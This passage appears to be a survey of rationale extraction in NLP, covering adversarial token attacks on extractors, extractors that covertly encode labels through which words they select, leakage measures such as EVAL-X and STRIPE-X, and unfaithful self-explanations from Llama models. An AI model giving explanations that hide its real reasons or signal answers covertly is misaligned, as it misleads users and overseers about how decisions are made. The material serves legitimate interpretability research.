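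The first term measures how far the new mask $m_{\text{adv}}$ is from $m^*$, the original mask with zeros added for the inserted tokens. The second term penalises any change in the prediction. The attacker needs access to the model's gradients, uses them to find candidate replacements for each token, and keeps whichever works best. In another version, the attacker tries to make the extractor select only the inserted tokens.

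The table compares this attack with the hand-written sentences of Chen and colleagues, both applied to SPECTRA on beer reviews. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched tokens | 91.7 | 91.1 | 38.6 | 26.9 |
| Hand-written sentences | 91.1 | 76.9 | 38.3 | 37.0 |

The hand-written sentences changed many predictions but hardly affected agreement with human highlights. The searched tokens hardly changed the predictions but lowered that agreement, so a user would see the same labels as before with noticeably worse reasons for them. In 57% of the affected beer reviews, the selection in Lei and colleagues' model shifted towards punctuation and other meaningless tokens.

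After the attack, SPECTRA still selected 83% of the words it had previously selected inside the human highlights. Much of the loss in agreement therefore came from junk added to the selection, including about half of the inserted tokens. The predictor could have ignored the junk and used the same evidence as before, so these results don't support the conclusion that the original rationales never mattered to the predictions. The attack is also easy to notice because it puts 25 strange tokens in a 143-word review.

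Zhang and colleagues tested five extractors on five datasets and found that the rationales of every extractor were vulnerable to the attack. Using BERT or training on human highlights did not prevent this, and neither did adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its predictions steady under attack.

### Whether to predict first or select first

Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Zheng and colleagues that the problem arises because the extractor can make the decision itself without anyone seeing it do so, but the two groups disagree about the remedy.

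Jacovi and Goldberg propose a method, predict-select-verify, that puts the decision first and makes it visible. The predictor reads the full text and gives its answer. The extractor then selects words, and the rationale fails verification unless the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. Since the answer comes before the selection, the selection cannot influence it, and a Trojan would serve no purpose. The method also loses no accuracy compared with the same predictor on full texts. On IMDB, the three extractors that select first made 13 to 22% more errors than similar full-text classifiers.

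Their own version uses BERT, which they also train on randomly highlighted texts so that it can handle fragments. The method explains why BERT chose one class over another. In one example, BERT classified a business article about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the title, it correctly classified the article as business, but adding back any one of the title words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought back the error.

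Zheng and colleagues object to selecting a rationale after the prediction, because that is what their thought experiment describes, a decision followed by a search for matching words. The rationales in the thought experiment would easily pass verification. If the black box classifies the beer review as positive, "lovely", "golden" and "gorgeous" will almost certainly lead to the same prediction. The Iran example would also pass, since the predictor reads the full review, predicts "negative" because of "Iran", and makes the same prediction from "disappointed" alone. The extractor no longer causes the decision, but the reader still doesn't learn that "Iran" caused it.

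Jacovi and Goldberg accept part of this. They note that "nice" would be a trivial explanation of the book-holder review even under their own method, and they don't claim that a verified rationale contains everything the predictor used. They defend the method by claiming only that it presents the words as support for a decision already made, which is true. That would be enough for someone who wants to know whether a passage counts as evidence for the model, but not for someone who suspects discrimination.

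Zheng and colleagues also object that verification relies on text with most of its words missing. Such fragments are unlike the texts a classifier normally learns from, so its answers may be arbitrary. Training on random highlights reduces this problem, and a later method goes further. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train one network to produce both a prediction from the full text and a score for each word. The words that score above a threshold form the rationale. The network then reads the text again with the other words hidden, and training minimises

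$$L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda L_{\text{faith}}+\xi L_{\text{card}},$$

where the first term is the ordinary prediction loss, the second penalises a different answer on the second reading, and the third penalises long rationales.

On IMDB, 98.05% of the rationales led to the same answer when BERT's standard mask token replaced the other words. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The rationales contained 29% of the words on average. With random words in place of the mask token, the rationales grew to 50% of the text, and 95.67% of them led to the same answer.

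Training the network on its own selections answers the objection about unfamiliar fragments, but it may bring back an older problem. The network could learn a code for its selections, as jointly trained extractors and predictors do. Its first answer would still come from the full text, but on the second reading it could reach the same answer by recognising which words it had kept. A high pass rate would not reveal this, and Bassan and colleagues did not test for it.

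Verification also leaves many rationales to choose from, because different sets of words can lead to the same answer. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) warns that explanations that only have to reproduce a prediction can be counter-intuitive. Asking for the shortest rationale would narrow the choice, but Bassan and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-complete when a fixed value replaces the hidden inputs, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

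Zheng and colleagues would keep selection before prediction, with an extractor that collects all the relevant evidence for every class, without favouring any, and leaves the decision to the predictor. They also insist that people must be able to understand how the extractor selects. Otherwise, they argue, a rationale is no better an explanation than the vector an image classifier computes just before its final layer. The classifier's whole decision passes through that vector too, but nobody regards it as an explanation, because the network that computes it is a black box.

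Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against relying on the order "select, then predict". An extractor that learns from the task's labels can always make a hidden decision before it selects, so the real order may be "predict, select, then predict". They thought the order could be trusted only if the extractor summarised the text without access to the task, and they knew of no model that did this.

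Zheng and colleagues require that the extractor be understandable, to rule out such hidden decisions, but they don't offer one that is, and their experiments suggest that neither of the two they tested qualifies. A fixed list of sentiment words would be easy to understand, but it would select only "good" from "not good".

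## Measuring how much the choice of words gives away the label

A predictor can use both the selected words and the fact that the extractor chose them. A small example shows the difference. An input has three parts, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals $X_1$. The extractor shows only $X_2$ when the label is 1 and only $X_3$ when it is 0.

A predictor trained on these selections learns that a visible $X_2$ means 1 and a visible $X_3$ means 0, so it is always right. The value of $X_2$ is a coin flip, independent of the label. Someone who knew that value, but not why the extractor had shown it, would guess the label correctly only 50% of the time. That person has one bit of uncertainty about the label and the predictor has none, so the extractor's choice reveals one bit, which is the entire label.

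The same subtraction works for any extractor. With $M$ for the mask, $Z$ for the selected words and $Y$ for the label,

$$\text{leak}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 P(Y\mid M,Z)-\log_2 P(Y\mid Z)\big].$$

The first probability takes into account that the extractor chose these words, while the second depends only on the words and their positions in the text. In the earlier example of the film about Iran, "disappointed" indicated a negative review 60% of the time by itself and 93% of the time when the extractor had selected it, a leak of about 0.42 bits.

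The jointly trained predictor estimates the first probability. Estimating the second requires a model that was not trained on the extractor's selections.

### An evaluator trained on random selections

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, obtain such a model by training it on random masks. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, receives inputs in which each part is visible with probability one half, whatever the input or its label. It learns to predict the label by maximising

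$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y\mid m(x,r))\big],$$

where $r$ is the random mask and $m(x,r)$ is the input with the other parts hidden. A perfectly trained evaluator gives the true label probabilities for every subset of the input. In the coin-flip example, it sees $X_2$ alone equally often with both labels, so it outputs 0.5 and exposes the code. An older method called ROAR (remove and retrain) trains a new model on inputs masked according to the explanation. That model can learn the code all over again.

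The same idea can be used to train extractors. REAL-X trains the predictor only on randomly masked inputs, so the predictor never adapts to the extractor. It trains the extractor to make short selections from which this predictor can predict the label.

Jethani and colleagues also prove that joint training favours encoding. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts as there are classes, the best solution under a length penalty selects at most one part of each input. Yu and colleagues' one-word code for beer reviews is one such solution.

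A second proof concerns parts of the input that only determine which other parts matter. In patients with chest pain, for example, a heart scan best predicts the risk of death when troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal. When troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A jointly trained extractor can select the right image and leave out troponin, because the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives.

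To test this, the researchers used synthetic data with eleven random numbers, where the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others affected the label. On three datasets, REAL-X selected the eleventh number every time, while three jointly trained methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant numbers, which made up 10.7% of its selections on the first dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE, one of the jointly trained methods.

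The difference was larger on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each method, the researchers chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of a network given the whole image. They optimised BASE-X, a control, in the same way as REAL-X but trained it jointly.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (joint) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
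| INVASE (joint) | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X (joint) | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected a single pixel per image. Its own predictor was almost always right, but EVAL-X was about as accurate as random guessing among ten digits. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative because it suggests that training the predictor on random masks accounts for most of the 30-point difference.

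On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate and BASE-X's was 74.3%. EVAL-X scored close to chance on their selections, with 54.0% for L2X's and 51.7% for BASE-X's. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29, but these rankings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

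### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea into a formal definition. Let $v$ be a set of positions in the input, $X_v$ the values at those positions, and $E_v$ an indicator that is 1 if the extractor selects exactly $v$. An extractor encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$Y \not\perp E_v \mid X_v=a.$$

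An extractor encodes the label when someone who already knows the selected values learns more about the label from knowing that the extractor selected them. This requires that the selected values don't fully determine the selection, and that the selection depends on something related to the label. An extractor that always selects the first ten words does not encode the label, and neither does one that selects words by coin flip.

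Most useful extractors probably encode a little under this definition. Suppose an extractor selects "gorgeous" when the word describes the beer but skips it when the word describes the bottle. This choice depends on the surrounding words, so the selection reveals more about the rating than the word alone does. How much an extractor encodes therefore matters more than whether it encodes at all.

Puli and colleagues measure the size with a quantity they call ENCODE-METER:

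$$\phi(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\big[I(E_v;Y\mid X_v=a)\big].$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, and the average is over the selections the extractor $e$ makes. The result is zero exactly when the extractor doesn't encode. In the coin-flip example it is one bit, or 0.69 in the paper's natural-logarithm units.

### Which scores put honest selections first

An evaluation score has *weak detection* if no encoding extractor can reach its best possible value, and *strong detection* if every extractor that doesn't encode scores higher than every one that does. Puli and colleagues test existing scores on an example with three coin flips, $A$, $B$ and $C$. The label equals $A$ with probability 0.9 if $C$ is 1, and equals $B$ with probability 0.9 if $C$ is 0. The table gives the scores of four extractors, calculated from these probabilities. STRIPE-X is the paper's own score, explained below.

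| What the extractor shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ and whichever of $A$ and $B$ matters | no | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of $A$ and $B$ matters | yes | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always $A$ | no | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always $C$ | no | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The extractor in the second row hides $C$, although $C$ determines what it shows. Testing the unselected inputs doesn't reveal this, because when the extractor shows $A$, the remaining $B$ and $C$ contain no information about the label and the selection looks complete. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR and FRESH give this extractor their best possible score and so fail even weak detection. They treat both methods as scores for the unselected inputs, whereas Jain and colleagues' FRESH trains its final predictor on the selected words.

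EVAL-X detects encoding only weakly. Its best score, −0.33, goes to the non-encoding extractor that shows two values. But if extractors can show only one value, the encoding extractor scores higher than both non-encoding alternatives. Length limits of this kind are standard in rationale extraction.

These EVAL-X scores are average log-probabilities. Accuracy would hide the problem completely, because an evaluator that guesses that the label equals the value it sees is right 90% of the time for both the first and the second extractor. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a practical case in which deliberately encoded selections of ten tokens from film reviews reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X.

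STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}_\alpha(e)=\text{EVAL-X}(e)-\alpha\,\phi(e).$$

Puli and colleagues use $\alpha=20$. An extractor that doesn't encode the label can't score below the label's negative entropy, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes, so a lower score indicates encoding. They prove that for any pair of encoding and non-encoding extractors, a large enough $\alpha$ ranks the two correctly. But the required $\alpha$ grows as the leak shrinks, so a fixed $\alpha$ can fail to penalize a small leak.

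### Dogs, cats and a rewritten film review

To test the scores on real images, Puli and colleagues combined a coloured patch with two photographs, each showing a dog or a cat. The upper photograph determined the label if the patch was blue, and the lower one did if it was red. Higher scores are better in every column.

| What the extractor shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
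| Colour and the relevant photograph | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| One of two colour patches, depending on the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the label | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the relevant photograph | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

STRIPE-X is the only score that ranks both non-encoding extractors above all the encoding ones. The researchers also trained REAL-X, which was designed to prevent encoding, to select a single patch. Because of this limit, it learned to encode by showing only the relevant photograph for every image in the dataset, as in the last row. Its predictor had learned no code, but the extractor could still use the colour to decide which photograph to show.

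The margin in the last row is smaller than it should be. The difference between the two scores implies an estimated leak of 0.023. If both colours are equally common and the photographs are clear, the true leak is about 0.22, so the network's estimate was only about a tenth of that. With $\alpha=10$ instead of 20, the score would have been −0.64, and the extractor would have passed the −0.69 threshold.

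The paper's last experiment tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on 10,000 generated reviews. A typical one reads "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The researchers asked the model for the sentiment about the film and the words that explained it. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. A user who saw only "resplendent" would not know that the model had swapped the two.

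The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold, even though the prompt included an instruction to list all the words the model looked at. Another instruction was to use as few words as possible, so the conflict between the two may partly explain why the model left some out.

### Leaking the label and leaking other words

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand set a stricter standard in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024). They define label leakage essentially as Puli and colleagues define encoding, which occurs when knowing that the extractor made the selection changes the probability of the label. They also define feature leakage, which occurs when this knowledge changes the probability of the values that the extractor left out.

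In their example, the label is the sum of two coin flips, each 0 or 1. The extractor shows the first value if both are 1, the second value if exactly one is 1, and nothing if both are 0. Each of the four possible inputs produces a different selection, so a predictor can recover both values and the label even though the extractor shows less than one value on average. The empty selection also reveals the label, because it occurs only when the sum is 0.

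An extractor avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the selected values. If two texts share the selected words, the extractor must be equally likely to select those words in both. An extractor that uses a number in the text to choose between two words breaks this rule, because its choice reveals something about the number. But this is not encoding as Puli and colleagues define it if the number is unrelated to the label. Their narrower definition is enough for judging whether a rationale gives away the label.

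Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods on a problem with ten binary inputs, small enough to calculate the lowest prediction error that any leak-free extractor could achieve at each selection length. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had errors below that limit, so they must leak. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two inputs, although the label depended on all ten. The REAL-X result fits the one with dogs and cats, since REAL-X's extractor sees every input before choosing values that lead to the right prediction, even from a predictor that doesn't decode the selection pattern.

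Their own method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), starts with everything hidden. At each step, it either stops or chooses which parts to reveal next, based only on the parts already revealed, and it can't hide a part again. The hidden values can't influence the selection because the extractor never receives them.

SUWR did well on synthetic data similar to that used for REAL-X. In one test, its area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was .810, compared with .748 for REAL-X and .818 for a predictor that received exactly the relevant inputs. But SUWR has to make its first selection before seeing any of the input. This is reasonable for images of clothing, where the same area often contains useful information, but much less so for text. In a beer review, the extractor could not immediately select "gorgeous" because it wouldn't know where the word was, and every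 word it revealed while searching would count as part of the rationale.

### Explanations for a chosen class

Many post-hoc methods, including SHAP and LIME, explain one class at a time by scoring how much each word supports that class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that explaining one class at a time can also give away the label, even though no extractor and predictor have learned a shared code.

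Suppose a review contains one word of praise and one of criticism, and the full text is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each word alone indicates its own class 80% of the time. An explanation for the true class shows only the praise when the review is positive and only the criticism when it is negative. An evaluator then gives the true label a probability of .80, although the full text justifies only .50, because the explanation hides the opposing word.

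In the paper's medical example, a hospital discharge note says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but without "denies", the chance could appear to be 80%.

An evaluator trained on random masks can't expose leakage by itself, because its prediction from the selected words is correct. Leakage shows when the selection predicts the label better than the full text does. The paper proves that this can't happen on average if the method has no access to the true label and the evaluator is accurate.

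The researchers tested seven methods of this kind on heart recordings, retinal images and discharge notes, explaining the true label each time. On all three datasets, the top-ranked parts often predicted the label better than the complete input did. The researchers also tested versions of SHAP that look for parts preserving the probabilities of all the classes. These mostly scored no higher than the full input, and where they scored slightly higher, on two datasets, the excess could only be an error in the evaluator. The class-specific methods exceeded the full-input score by more, so leakage probably explains most of their advantage.

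Using the predicted class instead of the true one prevents the explanation from beating the full text on average, but it can still make a particular prediction look too certain. Yu and colleagues' label-aware extractor has this weakness because it receives a classifier's prediction. Explaining the same class for every text is safer, because the choice of class then contains no information about any one text.

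### What the evaluator has to get right

All these measurements depend on accurate probabilities for partial inputs of any length. Training masks that hide each word with probability one half leave about 72 words of a 145-word review visible, and practically never as few as 14, a typical rationale length. The evaluator would then be scoring rationales far shorter than anything it was trained on. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave results similar to those of separate models trained on each subset, but a beer review has too many subsets to repeat that check.

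Puli and colleagues reduce this problem by training the evaluator on masks that the extractor produces, applied to inputs chosen at random. These masks have realistic lengths but no connection to the label. But their estimate of the leak also requires a model that predicts which mask the extractor will choose. In the Llama experiment, they kept only the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of the 10,000 reviews. The estimate would be much harder to make for ordinary reviews, where almost every text has a different mask.

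Errors in the evaluator can also reward bad selections. In another of their examples, two noise values are unrelated to the label, but a faulty evaluator always predicts 1 from the first and 0 from the second. An extractor that shows the first when the label is 1 and the second when it is 0 gets a perfect score. REAL-X trains the extractor against the evaluator, which would push the extractor to find such errors. REAL-X can also be hard to train on text. In the experiments for *Don't be fooled*, it failed to train on the discharge notes at any of the five penalty settings the researchers tried.

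Scoring explanations that are known to be bad can help catch a faulty score. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) takes explanations that describe how each input value affects a model's output, shuffles the effects among the values, and scores them again. The shuffled versions did worse than always predicting the model's average output, so the score does depend on the explanation's content. That study covers SHAP, LIME and two related methods, not extractors. A similar control for an extractor would keep its masks and replace the selected words with words from other texts. If the score hardly changed, it would depend mostly on the masks.

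A leak of zero doesn't make a rationale good. An extractor that always selects the first word of a beer review, or always the last ten words, has no leak. STRIPE-X ranks both above an extractor that finds the decisive adjective but leaves out the word that reverses its meaning. The one that finds the adjective may be more useful to a reader, so evaluations should report the leak as a separate figure alongside the EVAL-X score and the length of the selection.

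## High human agreement from imitation and from language models

An extractor trained to copy human highlights can match them closely. A language model can often do so without that training, because it has learned from human writing which words people would give as reasons. In both cases, the agreement may have little to do with how the model reached its prediction.

### What the highlight loss rewards

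ERASER includes human highlights for training as well as testing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore trained Lei and colleagues' extractor in two ways, once from labels alone and once with an extra loss for matching the highlights. Let $h_t$ be 1 if people highlighted word $t$ and 0 if they did not, and let $p_t$ be the extractor's probability of selecting it. With a weight $\mu$ on the extra loss, training minimises

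$$L_{\text{label}}+L_{\text{penalties}}-\mu\sum_t\big[h_t\log p_t+(1-h_t)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

The last term does not include the predictor. It is lowest when the extractor reproduces the human highlights, whether the predictor uses all of the highlighted words, one of them, or only their positions. Token F1 measures almost the same thing on new texts, so for an extractor trained this way, it mainly measures how well the extractor learned to imitate human highlighting.

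The placement of human highlights can itself reveal the label. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first one, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence for the first two labels, but could highlight words only in the second sentence for neutral pairs. A first sentence with no highlights therefore means the pair is neutral. An extractor that copied these highlights perfectly would have a token F1 of 1, and its mask would reveal the label of every neutral pair.

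### ERASER with and without highlight training

The table compares the two versions of the extractor. Performance is F1 for every dataset except CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, where it is accuracy.

| Dataset | Performance, labels only | Performance, with highlights | Token F1, labels only | Token F1, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | .461 | .461 | .000 | .000 |
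| BoolQ | .380 | .381 | .000 | .000 |
| Film reviews | .920 | .914 | .322 | .285 |
| FEVER | .718 | .719 | .000 | .234 |
| MultiRC | .648 | .655 | .000 | .456 |
| CoS-E | .476 | .477 | .000 | .331 |
| e-SNLI | .903 | .917 | .379 | .692 |

Highlight training raised token F1 by .23 to .46 on four datasets, but performance changed by at most 1.4 points. The highlight loss restored human agreement on MultiRC and CoS-E, where label-only training had degenerated, but not on Evidence Inference or BoolQ, whose texts are thousands of words long.

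Models with similar human agreement can differ widely in predictive performance. On e-SNLI, a pipeline that trained its two parts separately had about the same token F1 (.701) as the highlight-trained extractor, but its performance was .733, compared with .917 for the extractor.

DeYoung and colleagues also reported deletion scores for models that give each word a continuous score. They compared several ways of scoring the words for the same classifier, so the differences come from the explanations alone. The methods included attention weights and LIME, which removes words at random, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

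| Dataset | AUPRC, attention | AUPRC, LIME | AUPRC, random | Compr., attention | Compr., LIME | Compr., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | .417 | .280 | .259 | .129 | .187 | .058 |
| MultiRC | .244 | .208 | .186 | .036 | .213 | .029 |
| CoS-E | .606 | .544 | .594 | .080 | .223 | .072 |
| FEVER | .235 | .291 | .244 | .037 | .212 | .034 |
| e-SNLI | .395 | .513 | .357 | .105 | .437 | .081 |

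Attention agreed with people better than LIME did on the first three datasets, but LIME had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on all five. On CoS-E, LIME agreed with people less than random scores did, but deleting its top words lowered the classifier's confidence about three times as much as deleting random words. Part of LIME's lead is expected, because LIME finds important words by deleting words, and the test also works by deleting words.

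On the two remaining datasets, attention's apparently very high agreement with people may come from tied scores. Its AUPRC is .506 on Evidence Inference and .525 on BoolQ, against .014 and .074 for random scores. But if a model gave every word the same score, the precision-recall curve would have only two points, and the area under a straight line between them would be about .51 on Evidence Inference and .54 on BoolQ. Deleting the top-scoring words had almost no effect on either dataset.

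### HateXplain and the trained attention head

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts for *HateXplain*, which annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. In the hateful and offensive posts, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label, about five of the 23 words in an average post. The researchers averaged these highlights into a target for the model's attention weights and penalised weights that differed from it. They measured comprehensiveness by deleting the five top-scoring words.

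| Classifier | Trained on highlights | Explanation | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | no | attention | .369 | .278 | .001 |
| Recurrent network | yes | attention | .506 | .281 | .039 |
| Recurrent network | yes | LIME | .407 | .343 | −.075 |
| BERT | no | attention | .497 | .447 | .057 |
| BERT | yes | attention | .411 | .424 | .160 |
| BERT | yes | LIME | .452 | .500 | .004 |

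Of the ten combinations that Mathew and colleagues tested, the recurrent network's attention had the highest token F1 but the second-lowest comprehensiveness. Training on highlights raised its agreement by .137 and its comprehensiveness by only .003. BERT with highlight training and LIME had the highest comprehensiveness and the lowest span agreement (an IOU F1 of .112), although its token F1 ranked fourth. Mathew and colleagues also report that a heavier highlight loss improved agreement and sufficiency but worsened comprehensiveness.

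Training on human highlights did not always teach models to imitate them. BERT's attention agreed less with people after this training, perhaps because the researchers had chosen the weight of the highlight loss based on classification performance.

A later method imitates human highlights much more successfully. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) supervised one of BERT's 144 attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over the words. As they raised the weight of the highlight loss from 0 to 100, token F1 on HateXplain rose from .122 to .678, while classification F1 hardly moved, from .671 to .694. Every head they tried in the same layer reached a token F1 of about .65.

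The researchers interpret this as the model having learned to focus on the evidence people use. But if any head can learn to reproduce the highlights while the classifications stay nearly the same, the head could just have learned a second task alongside classification. At the setting they chose, comprehensiveness was .417, slightly below the .447 that Mathew and colleagues had reported for BERT's attention without highlight training.

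The gap was wider on Portuguese posts. Eilertsen and colleagues' method had the highest token F1 in the comparison (.745) and the lowest comprehensiveness (.454), while LIME applied to the same pretrained model had .670 and .909. The LIME figures come from another paper, so the two tests may differ in detail. The method also had the best sufficiency score, −.036. The selected words were therefore enough for the prediction, but the model could often make it without them, which would be expected if the rest of the post also contained evidence. Low comprehensiveness alone doesn't prove that the model ignored the highlighted words.

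*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) criticises this line of work for measuring human agreement with the same word-importance scores that were trained to match the highlights. Other ways of estimating word importance may show that the classifier relies on different words. The paper concludes that researchers have overstated how much training on highlights makes classifiers rely on the words people mark.

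### Whether human highlights help a model learn

Copying human highlights would be more useful if they contained what a model needs. Kamp and colleagues tested whether they do on fourteen versions of six tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and recognising arguments. They trained BERT, ModernBERT and two small GPT-style models with three seeds each. For every task, they measured the sufficiency of the human highlights, how well a model could learn to find the highlighted words, and how much classification improved when training pulled the model's attention towards them.

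They expected the most sufficient highlights to help most, but the benefits were irregular. Average classification F1 rose in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, and the bootstrap intervals point to a consistent gain in only about ten. BERT gained most when recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data, where F1 rose by 14%, from .69 to about .79, compared with 1% on familiar topics. ModernBERT improved by 22% on one version of HateXplain, but it started from a low .50 and remained behind BERT.

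Sufficiency did not reliably predict any of this. For BERT, tasks with more sufficient highlights tended to benefit more, but the correlation of −.49 is based on six datasets and is not significant (p = .33). Sufficiency was also unrelated to how easily a model learned to find the highlighted words.

For individual texts, the pattern seemed to reverse. Kamp and colleagues compared the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where the highlights alone were least adequate, with the lowest-scoring tenth. On the argument task with unfamiliar topics, the highlight-trained BERT was right 62 percentage points more often on the high-scoring texts. This is their main reason for treating the score as a measure of the omitted context.

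Part of that difference follows from arithmetic. Kamp and colleagues compute sufficiency for the correct label. With two classes, the score can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, and so classifies it correctly. The score can fall below −0.5 only if the model classifies the text incorrectly. The scores came from the model trained without highlights, but the version trained with them probably makes the same prediction on most texts, so a high score would go with a correct prediction even if the highlights were useless.

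One of their two versions of HateXplain kept every word that any annotator had highlighted, and the other kept only the words that all annotators had highlighted. The larger selection had better sufficiency scores with all four models and mostly gave larger gains, so words that annotators disagree about may still be useful evidence.

### Asking a language model for its evidence

Many users now get highlights by asking a language model which words led to its answer. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compared such highlights with human ones. The 2026 version covers four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral), none of which was trained on the tasks. For sentiment and forced labour, each model first classified the text and then, if the label was correct,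 listed the relevant words.

| Task | Human–model agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, English film reviews | mostly .4 to .6 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | .12 to .17 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | .19 to .27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | .21 to .48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | .27 to .41 |
| Climate claims | .12 to .24 |

The film reviews are single sentences, while the forced-labour texts are news articles of about 945 tokens. Agreement was higher for overtime and violence, which have obvious keywords such as "hours" and "sexual", than for abuse of vulnerability. For the climate claims, the human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only .36, so the models had no clear standard to match. Gemma 3 agreed well with people on forced labour, although it classified the texts poorly.

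To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle gradually masked words and tracked the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and the alternative. When they masked the models' own highlights, the gap shrank at least as fast as with human highlights, and faster than with two gradient-based methods. It shrank fastest as they masked the first 5 to 10% of the text.

However, the highlights had no order of importance, so the researchers created one by masking, at each step, the highlighted words whose removal most reduced the model's support for the correct answer. When they masked the same highlights in random order, the effect was much weaker. They ordered the human highlights the same way, so that comparison is fair, but for the gradient-based methods they used each method's own ranking. Those methods also gave a lot of weight to formatting tokens in the prompt. The results support the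 claim that the models' highlights include influential words, but not that every highlighted word mattered. They also exclude wrong answers, which are often the ones users most want explained.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) kept the models' wrong answers in their analysis in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They asked each model for as many words as people had highlighted, masked those words, and counted how often the answer changed. The table gives results in percent for e-SNLI after the researchers trained the models on the task. The gradient method ranks words by how strongly the output responds to small changes in them.

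| Words masked | Mistral: F1 | Mistral: changed | Llama 2: F1 | Llama 2: changed | Llama 3: F1 | Llama 3: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the model | 35.3 | 16.3 | 44.3 | 33.0 | 30.0 | 22.3 |
| Ranked highest by gradient | 49.7 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 44.6 | 45.0 |
| Random | 26.5 | 27.0 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| Highlighted by people | 100 | 50.0 | 100 | 50.0 | 100 | 51.0 |

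Llama 2's list matched the words people chose almost as well as the gradient method's selection, but masking it changed far fewer answers. The words Mistral and Llama 3 listed matched people's choices better than random words did, but masking them changed fewer answers than masking random words. This last comparison is somewhat unfair to the lists, because the models sometimes gave too few words or words that weren't in the text, and masking fewer words changes fewer answers.

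### Convincing highlights without a code

Joint training gives an extractor an incentive to signal the label through the words it selects, for example by selecting a comma for "positive". A language model that answers first and lists words afterwards lacks this incentive, because it has already produced its answer from the full text and no predictor learns to decode its lists. It would have the incentive if a developer trained it to produce lists from which a second model could recover the answer.

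The choice of words can still depend on the answer. A model that has just called a review positive can look for praise, much as the model designed by Zheng and colleagues makes a hidden decision and then picks words that match it. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 often listed an adjective but left out the sentence that determined whether it applied to the film. This happened without joint training.

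Llama 2's results before the extra training on e-SNLI show how little agreement can reveal. Its lists had an F1 of 45.7%, the best of the five methods that Fayyaz and colleagues tried on that model and well above the 26.5% for random words. But masking the entire input changed none of its answers. The model chose "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs, apparently whatever they contained, so no choice of words could have explained its answers. For the agreement score, the researchers asked for words that supported the *correct* label, which the model had chosen only 38% of the time, so the score measured how well Llama 2 could find evidence for an answer it was given.

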